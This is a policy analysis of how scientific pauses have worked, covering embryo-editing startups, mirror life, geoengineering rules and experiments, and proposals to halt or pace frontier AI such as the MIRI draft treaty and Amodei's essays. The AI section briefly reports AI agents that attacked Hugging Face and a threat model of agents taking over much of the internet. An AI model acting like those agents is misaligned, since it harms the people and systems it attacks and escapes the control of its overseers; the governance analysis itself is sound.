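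In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a longer halt. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) asks for ten years, stronger legal bans, and limits on access to equipment and materials. It also proposes denying academic and financial rewards to researchers who go ahead without approval. The organisations repeated the call that November in response to new companies. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) adds conditions for ending the halt, including safety data from several generations of primates, which might well take more than ten years to collect.

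The organisations' safety argument is strong, but their members also have a commercial interest in the halt. Many develop treatments for people who already have a genetic disease. These treatments can cost $2 million or more per patient, while embryo-editing companies hope to charge about $5,000 per embryo.

### What the companies have done since

Two of the first American embryo-editing companies have closed, but not because of the calls for a moratorium. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after a dispute between its founders, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese site 凤凰网 in *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026).

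Other companies are continuing:

- **Preventive**, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025. Its investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It promises to establish whether editing is safe before selling it.
- **Origin Genomics**, in New York, is the new company of Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes its scientists testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases.
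- **Nucleus Genomics** sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics. It is paying for research on heritable editing at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing to its customers eventually.

There is no sign that any of them has tried to start a pregnancy. Their laboratory work doesn't break the proposed moratorium, which covers only the use of edited embryos to make babies, but it does bring that step closer. Zimmer (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed two genes in the same human embryo, though some embryos ended up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, which could cause medical problems in a child.

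In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Tie hopes that Origin's data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Bootstrap's founder, Chase Denecke, expected the first customers to travel to countries with looser rules on fertility treatment. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo fears such "genome-editing tourism". For now, a lack of money may restrain these companies more than any norm, because few investors understand the technology and some refuse to invest on ethical grounds.

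### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists have for decades made mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

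In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by their shape, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the group published a 299-page technical analysis and thought the technology was at least a decade away. Several members had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds as they worked through the evidence.

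Agreement was easier at that stage because hardly anyone had to give up a career or a product. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes mirror life as a minor and lightly funded subfield. The proposed limit also did not restrict research on mirror molecules. The scientists had pooled their evidence before anyone was ready to create mirror life, and Bostrom and colleagues propose such pooling as one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse.

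Waiting would have been dangerous as well as harder. RAND, an American research institute, warned in a July 2026 study that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 could test the hazards and then resume, but nobody could safely release a few mirror bacteria to find out whether they spread.

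Scientists disagree mostly about where to stop on the way to a mirror cell. The most disputed step is a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider it a red line. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who has worked towards one, has argued that speculation about mirror organisms is no reason to stop research on mirror molecules. Some doubt also remains about the danger itself. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure might make infecting cells harder, even if it helped the bacterium avoid the immune system.

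The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning knew of no one still trying to make mirror bacteria, although BBC Science Focus notes that the EU, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) points out that the US policy of July 2026 bans the creation of mirror organisms as gain-of-function work. Two private funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have also refused to fund such work, according to ECOticias. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to clarify the red lines.

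As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life. RAND recommends that the United States start with China and share research openly, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work. It says some people may still want to make a mirror organism because they reject the warnings or think they could control it as a weapon.

### Conditions that help a pause

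Five conditions seem to help a scientific pause last, but none is enough by itself, and some pauses have lasted without one or more of them.

| Case | Few able to do the work | Shared funder | Narrow scope | Stated exit | Little profit at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fairly few | Mostly, in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held in open research |
| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | Yes | Partly | Yes | A date, which passed | Yes | Held |
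| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A new policy | Yes | Held for funded work |
| US order of 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Stopped funded work |
| Heritable genome editing | No | No | Yes | Disputed | No | He acted before the formal calls |
| Mirror life | Yes | No | Yes | Proof of safety, no date | Yes | Not yet tested |

A pause is easier to organise when few laboratories can do the work. Only a few teams in the world could do the ferret experiments, so one statement reached nearly all of them. Embryo editing needs much less specialised equipment, and He Jiankui showed that one determined scientist can break a consensus. Yet apart from the three children from his project, there are no confirmed births of gene-edited children. His imprisonment and disgrace have probably deterred others, so restraint is possible even when many people are able to do the work.

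The NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines because most laboratories depended on its grants. Preventive has investors who want the research to go ahead, so it doesn't need an NIH grant. As the 2025 order shows, a dominant funder can also stop work whether or not scientists think it is dangerous, so compliance with its rules is poor evidence that the rules are sensible.

A narrow halt is easier to accept because most research can continue. The 1974 signatories named two types of experiment. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, argues for similarly narrow red lines on mirror life in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The 2025 order was not this narrow, and even supporters of stricter oversight complain about the policy that followed. But a halt can also be too narrow. The embryo-editing companies can develop everything except the final step without breaking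 the proposed moratorium. Scientists campaigning against mirror life similarly worry that other biological research might accidentally make it feasible.

A stated end point for a pause matters most to researchers who want to resume their work. Berg's group promised a meeting within months, and it took place. The flu researchers kept to their pause after its 60-day deadline passed, perhaps because they could see governments working on the rules. The mirror-life scientists set no end date, and their proposal has met less resistance than the others because hardly anyone is waiting to resume.

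All the successful voluntary pauses were easier because little profit was at stake. In 1974 no biotechnology industry had sales to lose, and a flu laboratory that stops for a year loses time and perhaps a grant. A frontier AI developer that paused would lose far more. But He Jiankui's case shows that a lack of profit does not guarantee restraint, because he seems to have wanted scientific fame at least as much as money. Commercial pressure on embryo editing is now growing, and Nucleus already has clinics that could sell the service if one country allowed it.

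## How governments have tried to restrain private climate experiments

Researchers initiated most of the pauses in biology, but governments intervened early in climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the environment to counter global warming. They acted through treaties on biodiversity and on dumping at sea, and several of the people they hoped to restrain were entrepreneurs with products or services to sell.

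### What a small group can do

Ocean fertilisation means adding a nutrient, usually iron, to seawater. Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift near the surface, lack iron in large parts of the ocean, so a small dose can start a bloom. The algae take up carbon dioxide as they grow. According to the United Nations' *Geoengineering*, the removal lasts only if the carbon sinks or ends up in sediment before decay releases it. *Marine geoengineering*, from the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), lists harmful algal blooms and disrupted food webs among the risks. A group needs only a ship and some iron sulphate, which is sold as a moss killer. On the high seas, it doesn't need permission from any coastal state.

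Stratospheric aerosol injection imitates a large volcanic eruption. An aircraft or balloon releases sulphur dioxide at 15 to 25 kilometres. Over about a month the gas turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect a little sunlight back into space. Particles last more than a year and a half at 20 kilometres but only days near the ground, so releasing the gas at that height takes about a hundredth of the material for the same cooling (Parson and Keith 2024, *Solar Geoengineering*).

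Testing the idea is much easier than cooling the planet. Parson and Keith estimate that a significant global effect would take about a million tonnes of sulphur a year. They think even a great power would need a decade or more to prepare, and that other countries would notice. Many more actors could manage a tenth of that or less within a few years. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. But Peterson and Nicholson (2026), in *When Governance Lags*, note that some analysts think one country or a small coalition could go ahead alone. The free-driver problem is therefore mainly about states. For now, a private group can run experiments, develop equipment and start a political row.

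### The biodiversity decisions

Almost every country except the United States belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). In Bonn in May 2008, its members agreed a decision on ocean fertilisation, quoted in ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation opposed to geoengineering. They asked each other, and urged other governments, to ensure that no fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. They exempted small research studies "within coastal waters", provided nobody used them to sell carbon offsets. Oceanographers found this exemption odd, because the water that lacks iron is mostly far from the coast.

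In 2010 the members extended the idea to all climate-related geoengineering, but in weaker language. The text in the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* "invites" governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider guidance against any geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until it is scientifically justified and its risks have been properly considered. The exception now covers small studies "in a controlled setting" that are needed to gather specific data and have been thoroughly assessed beforehand.

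People have disagreed ever since about how binding this decision is. A magazine of the American Chemical Society reported it under the headline *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering*, and ETC Group calls it a moratorium. Parson and Keith consider it a non-binding statement of concern. They are right that it isn't legally binding, since an invitation to consider guidance creates no duty. But a government that ignores the decision can expect criticism, because the members have reaffirmed it several times and in 2024 went further, urging each other to ensure its implementation, as ETC Group reports.

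The research exception is just as unclear. A "controlled setting" might mean only a laboratory, which would rule out every outdoor test, or it might include a closely monitored area of the atmosphere. A footnote defines geoengineering as technology that reduces sunlight or stores carbon "on a large scale". A balloon with 400 grams of sulphur dioxide may not meet that definition, in which case it would need no exception.

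Few governments seem to have done much about the decision. According to the CBD, when the treaty's secretariat asked members in 2013 what measures they had taken, three replied that year. InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering* records that in 2016 the members noted that "very few" had responded. In 2012 they had acknowledged that there was no common understanding of where a global control system should sit. The restriction is supposed to apply until such a system exists, but nobody is responsible for building one.

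### The London Protocol and its unfinished amendment

The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it, regulate dumping at sea. They did not obviously apply to ocean fertilisation, because someone who spreads iron to grow algae is not throwing it away. In 2008 the members of both treaties resolved that they should allow fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research.

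In 2010 the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol adopted a framework for telling ocean fertilisation research from commerce. A government first checks whether a project has a real scientific purpose, then examines how much material would enter the water, what it could harm, how large the risk is and how the organisers would manage it. Only a project that passes both stages should go ahead. Neither the framework nor the parties' 2008 resolution on ocean fertilisation is binding.

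In 2013 the members of the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the system binding. Governments would have to prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless the list allowed them to issue a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only kind listed so far, and governments could issue permits for it only for legitimate research. The members can add other techniques, but the amendment deals with placing matter in the sea, so it would not cover sulphur released from an aircraft.

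The amendment is not in force. Two thirds of the Protocol's members must accept it first. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains this rule in connection with an earlier amendment. The Protocol has more than 50 members, so at least 34 must accept. Britain accepted it first, in June 2016, and the IMO counted nine acceptances in 2025. At that rate, the amendment would take effect around 2050, and it would bind only the countries that had accepted it.

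When too few countries accepted a 2009 amendment on exporting carbon dioxide for storage to bring it into force, the members agreed in 2019 that governments could apply it provisionally. They could try the same with the geoengineering amendment, but so far they have relied on persuasion. According to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, in 2025 they drew up a plan to win more acceptances and noted the growing number of marine projects, some of them commercial.

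In October 2026 they adopted assessment frameworks for research on three techniques: ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances to seawater, and sinking plant matter. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that projects must include consultation, peer review and transparent reporting. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) stresses that the frameworks do not give general permission for commercial projects. The members had also been drafting a framework for making the sea surface or the clouds above it more reflective, but it was not among those adopted.

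### Iron in the ocean

The 2008 biodiversity decision faced its first serious test eight months later, in January 2009, when the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for LOHAFEX. This joint experiment by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography was to spread about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. ETC Group and other campaigners objected that the site was far from "coastal waters". Germany's environment ministry, embarrassed because the country had hosted the Bonn meeting, asked for a halt.

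The German research ministry suspended the experiment while the ship was at sea. It commissioned scientific and legal reviews from other institutes and let the scientists proceed about two weeks later. Small crustaceans ate much of the bloom, and little carbon sank. The decision had no legal force, but it led to an outside review that the project would not otherwise have had.

Three years later, a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett in British Columbia spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, a few hundred kilometres from shore. Russ George, an American businessman, had told the villagers that the iron would revive their salmon and earn money from carbon credits. The site and the commercial purpose both put the release outside the 2008 exception.

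Canadian officials heard of the plan beforehand and, according to the government, warned the company that it would need permission. Other countries learned of the release only in October 2012, three months later, from a report in *The Guardian*. The members of the London treaties expressed "grave concern", and within a year they adopted the 2013 amendment. Canadian investigators searched the company's offices and the company dismissed George, but nobody is known to have faced charges.

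### Balloons and sprayers

Harvard's SCoPEx project was as open as any experiment in the field. In 2014 its scientists, including Keith, proposed releasing a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon and measuring how it changed the surrounding air. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, points out that an ordinary plane flight emits more. In 2019 Harvard set up an independent advisory committee that included Talati.

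The team wanted to test the balloon platform in northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing anything. Leaders of the Indigenous Sámi people objected. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that they thought the project violated their philosophy towards the Earth and did nothing about the causes of climate change. The committee advised against going ahead, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, although no law had forbidden it.

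In 2024, scientists from the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how it might brighten clouds. They had checked that this was legal, but local officials learned the full scope of the experiment only after it had started. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no danger to health or the environment.

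In 2022, Make Sunsets co-founder Luke Iseman launched two balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide from Baja California without consulting anyone. He did not track whether they reached the stratosphere. In January 2023, weeks after the launches became public, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit such experiments. It complained that the company had neither notified the government nor obtained its consent, and it cited the 2010 biodiversity decision. In this case the decision did have an effect, because it gave a government a ready-made justification for acting.

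The company simply moved to the United States and continued launching balloons and selling "cooling credits". Many specialists dislike it as much as environmental groups do. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports their complaint that it discredits more responsible research. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the launches. Money may prove a stronger constraint, since the company has 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

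### Stardust

Stardust has far more money than Make Sunsets and hopes to sell a complete cooling system to governments. SRM360 calls it the largest recipient of funds in a field of mostly non-profit and public research. Its backers include venture capital funds and Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company. Yanai Yedvab, its chief executive, expects the technology to be ready by the end of the decade. Meyer (2025) reports that he has promised not to deploy it until governments authorise its use. The promise does not cover tests, and it leaves open how many governments would have to agree. If approval from one paying government were enough, the promise would not protect countries that objected.

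The company kept its particle secret for its first years. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) described a plan to test the particles inside an aircraft flying through the stratosphere in April 2026. The test would release nothing, so a rule based on the amount released would not cover it. The company appears to have done some outdoor work, but SRM360 lists the status, place and dates of that work as undisclosed.

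Critics have at least got Stardust to release some information. In spring 2026 the company published guiding principles and safety requirements. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* includes reactions from three experts. Talati objected that the company had written its own rules and that no independent body could verify them. Janos Pasztor, whose 2024 report on governance Stardust had endorsed, asked how it would put the principles into practice. Marianna Linz of Reflective, a non-profit research group, thought it was already violating them by keeping its research secret. In May, according to Hiar's *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026), the company disclosed that the particles were silica and released six studies that it plans to submit for peer review.

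This is a real improvement, but Stardust chose the timing, and it had raised its $75 million before outsiders could examine the particle.

### A moratorium with two thresholds

In a 2013 article in *Science*, Parson and Keith proposed a way to separate harmless tests from dangerous ones. Governments would declare a moratorium on interventions above a large threshold. Research below a much smaller threshold could proceed under ordinary safety rules as long as it was open. Governments would decide what to do about the range in between later, once they had some experience.

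They measured size by the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre averaged over the globe. Their suggested thresholds were about 0.01 for the moratorium and 0.000001 for small research. For comparison, the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps a little over 2 watts per square metre. If a million tonnes of sulphur a year reflects roughly 0.5 watts, which is in line with the effects of large eruptions, the thresholds translate as follows:

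| Activity | Sulphur | Rough effect (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Lockley's 2022 balloon | 0.2 kg | 0.0000000001 |
| Upper limit for open small research | 2 tonnes | 0.000001 |
| Start of the moratorium | 20,000 tonnes a year | 0.01 |
| A tenth of a full programme | 100,000 tonnes a year | 0.05 |
| Full programme | 1 million tonnes a year | 0.5 |

Useful experiments fit easily under the lower limit. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* reports on a 2014 workshop that drew up realistic proposals, partly because many commentators had assumed that any worthwhile test would affect other countries. But Make Sunsets' balloons also fit under the limit, so size alone does not distinguish a careful team from a careless one. That distinction has to come from the requirement to be open, which somebody must enforce.

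Agreeing on a threshold is also hard. Before the SPICE project, an international initiative started by the Royal Society tried to set a size below which research would need no special rules. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* describes how the initiative's members could not agree where the line should be, or whether there should be one. People who worry about what a test leads to will not be reassured that it releases only a few kilograms of material.

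The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, proposed something similar in 2023. It called for a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, and for more research, which for-profit organisations should not lead (*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises the plan). Parson and Keith reported in 2024 that no state had adopted the moratorium. They would extend it to smaller deployments, such as the 100,000 tonnes in the table, which might not detectably change any country's weather but could provoke other states and prepare the way for a full programme.

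Jesse Reynolds, a legal scholar who has written extensively on geoengineering, has pointed out that any such moratorium must settle which activities it covers, who must comply, what legal form it takes and how it can end. The biodiversity decision is weak on all of these. Its definition depends on an unspecified "large scale", it invites compliance rather than requiring it, and it does not specify who decides when the science is adequate. A better text would name a body to judge that and set a review date, so that a halt could not continue merely because nobody had reviewed it.

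### The argument over a non-use agreement

Some opponents want much more than a moratorium on large projects. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organisations support an international non-use agreement. Under it, governments would promise not to deploy solar geoengineering, fund its development, grant patents on it, allow outdoor experiments or support it as a policy option in international institutions.

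Supporters argue that the harm could be uneven and impossible to predict, that the prospect of a technical fix could weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that several generations might have to keep spraying. Gupta and colleagues show that such an agreement would have precedents. A small group of states and campaigners secured the 1997 landmine treaty despite American opposition, and the treaty still influenced what the United States did abroad. The nuclear test ban treaty prohibits even peaceful explosions. Rules on whaling and Antarctica allow research, but scientists must publish their results and may not use the work for profit.

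Parson and Keith reply that accepting this argument would block the research that could show whether the feared harms are real. They also worry that ignorance would make a hasty decision by one country more likely. They cite experiments in which people who learned about solar geoengineering became more supportive of emissions cuts or did not change their views. They admit that these studies don't settle what would happen if fossil fuel companies began promoting solar geoengineering as a substitute for cuts.

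The ban on outdoor experiments of any size is the weakest part of the proposal. It would have stopped SCoPEx, which could have revealed problems with the particles, but would do little to restrain a company that tests them inside an aircraft. The ban on patents is better targeted because Stardust's business depends on owning its particle. A government could refuse such patents without waiting for a treaty, although companies might respond by becoming even more secretive.

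In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Bruggink, Low and colleagues asked why Stardust's fundraising surprised advocates of geoengineering as well as dismaying them. The paper's opponents can answer that private money arrived while public research was small and under attack. Both explanations are plausible, and one company is not enough evidence to choose between them.

### Whom the rules restrained

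The cases suggest that openness made a project easier to stop.

| Case | Who knew beforehand | Planned or actual release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | Two governments, campaigners | About 20 tonnes of iron sulphate | Went ahead after two weeks |
| Haida Gwaii, 2012 | The village, some Canadian officials | About 100 tonnes of iron sulphate | Went ahead |
| SCoPEx, 2014–24 | The public | A few kilograms | Never flew |
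| Alameda, 2024 | Few local officials | Under 100 tons of sea salt a year | Stopped after it started |
| Make Sunsets, from 2022 | Nobody in Mexico | Grams to kilograms per balloon | Moved country and continued |
| Stardust, from 2023 | Investors | Undisclosed | Continues |

The biodiversity decisions clearly changed events only twice, when Germany ordered its review and when Mexico acted against Make Sunsets. Local opposition stopped SCoPEx and the Alameda sprayer, and might have done so without the decisions. The non-binding rules restrained people who depended on a government or university and cared about their reputation there, but not people with private money, especially in the United States, which is not a party to the biodiversity treaty or the London Protocol.

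The rules also seem to have discouraged careful researchers more than careless ones. LOHAFEX was the last of thirteen scientific experiments with iron in the open ocean since the early 1990s, and no research team is known to have run another in the following decade. The rules were probably not the only reason, because LOHAFEX and some earlier experiments had disappointing results. Talati reports that some solar geoengineering scientists have seen transparent projects fail and now wonder whether to be less open.

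However, the careless projects have not grown large. Nobody is known to have repeated the Haida Gwaii release at that scale, and Make Sunsets is running short of money. Disapproval may have deterred investors and buyers of credits even where it had no legal effect. The main evidence against this is Stardust, which raised its largest sum 15 years after the 2010 decision.

Disclosing an experiment does not always end it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding 22 solar geoengineering projects, including five small outdoor experiments. Talati sits on the independent committee that oversees them. The program has drawn criticism from prominent scientists and many requests for documents, but it has public funding and government backing, which SCoPEx lacked. The committee oversees only projects the agency funds.

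A duty to give notice would be fairer if it applied to everyone who releases material outdoors, whoever funds the work. The United States already has a modest version, a 1971 law that requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it to the government, normally at least ten days ahead. This includes releasing particles to change how much sunlight reaches the Earth, and Make Sunsets has filed such reports. The law gives officials no power to block a project, sets a maximum fine of $10,000, and does not require anyone to notify other countries.

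## Proposals to halt or slow frontier AI

No international body has adopted a restriction on frontier AI, not even a non-binding one like the biodiversity treaty's decisions on geoengineering. Calls for a halt have come mainly from scientists and campaigners and have become more precise since 2023. The heads of the leading companies reject a halt, but since September 2026 they have publicly supported going slower, which they call "pacing".

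### Early proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. No leading company stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

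The letter did not specify how to measure a model's power or how to decide when training could resume. Altman complained at the time that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about the research, but the signatories also wanted auditors and regulators. Those take years to establish, and the United States still had no binding federal rules for frontier AI in late 2026.

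Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a more exact trigger later in 2023. Their scheme, "coordinated pausing", has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. It notifies the other developers, which pause related work.
4. They all study the dangerous ability and add safeguards.
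5. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law could hold the companies to the scheme. It combines notice with a moratorium and, unlike the six-month letter, makes clear how the pause would end. But the pause begins only after a developer has built the dangerous model, and it depends on tests that can fail to detect the danger.

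### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

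The proposed prohibition would not stop work on current models unless somebody decided that the work led to superintelligence. The statement did not say who would decide this, or who would judge whether the scientists agreed. The statement's two conditions resemble those that the organisers of the 2015 genome-editing summit set for gene-edited babies, although in that case it was clear what would count as a prohibited birth.

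In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Officials can check a building site far more easily than an algorithm, but companies could keep training models on the chips they already have.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has published the most detailed plan for a halt. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop superintelligence from being built. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt.

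The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval before the run starts |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Banned |

Post-training means further training of a model after its initial run. The draft also counts any new training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, because a company could otherwise keep improving an old model.

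For a training run in the middle band, a government must report the training code, the data and the expected FLOP to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

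An alternative *Article IV*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats 30 days without an answer as approval, though the treaty's agency can extend the deadline. This protects developers from a slow agency. Requiring written approval instead prevents a run from going ahead because an overloaded agency did not answer, as the Cartagena Protocol does for modified organisms. But it also gives each rival a veto over medium-sized runs in the other's country, which either could use to hold up harmless commercial work.

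The head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of only the United States and China, and either can refuse. The likely failure is deadlock, which would gradually make the thresholds less restrictive because the same amount of computation produces a better model each year.

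### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, after t years a run at the legal limit would be worth:

10^24 × 3^t FLOP, measured by the algorithms in use when the treaty began

After five years, a legal run would be equivalent to about 2.4×10^26 FLOP, and in under six years it would match Grok 4's 5×10^26. A single invention can also produce about two years of ordinary progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

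The draft would prohibit research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make cheating harder to detect. It would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because a limit on computation alone would eventually require governments to monitor home computers.

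The need for some such restriction follows from the arithmetic, but the restriction is hard to keep narrow. Biologists in 1974 could name two types of experiment to avoid, but an AI researcher who finds a way to train a medical model with a third of the computation has probably found a way to train a general model with less computation too. Scher and colleagues hope to check compliance partly by interviewing the researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That small number has become less reassuring since 2025, because AI agents can now do more of the work for someone with fewer of those skills.

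### What the treaty would do to current models

The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. At the same efficiency and rental price, a run of that size would cost about $1 million, and OpenAI's whole fleet could finish it in 17 minutes. Even some efficient models of early 2025 exceeded the threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that used about three times as much computation.

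No company could therefore train a new frontier model. Companies could keep running their existing models, and anyone could keep using existing open-weight models, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to prevent this. The proposal would cap post-training of these models at 10^23 FLOP. That much computing costs roughly $100,000 at Grok 4's price per FLOP, far less than frontier developers spend on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that turns a model into a capable agent.

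The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training creates a safety problem, because developers also use post-training to correct dangerous behaviour. A company that discovered a serious flaw in a model with millions of users might need to exceed the limit to fix it. The technical body can authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, but any real treaty would need a fast way to approve such fixes.

The draft regulates training because Scher and colleagues think the models of 2025 are safe to run. They warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be more invasive. Models may already have reached that point. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that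 Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Governments signing a treaty today would have to limit what existing models may work on, or accept that those models will help find the cheaper methods the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Pacing

Amodei's September essay proposes slowing the improvement of AI without stopping training. He says he changed his mind because AI began to speed up its own development around the summer, and because he thinks a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He believes an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

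Amodei wants every frontier company to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States would seek agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for those talks, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. So Amodei does not entirely rule out a halt, though in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

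The November essay sets out principles for legislation. Besides risk assessments and evaluators, Amodei wants testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

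The proposed speed limit would require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety research.

How much this slows development depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose it makes the work k times as fast as the old model does. Researchers can still use the old model during a wait of W days, so:

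delay = W × (1 − 1/k)

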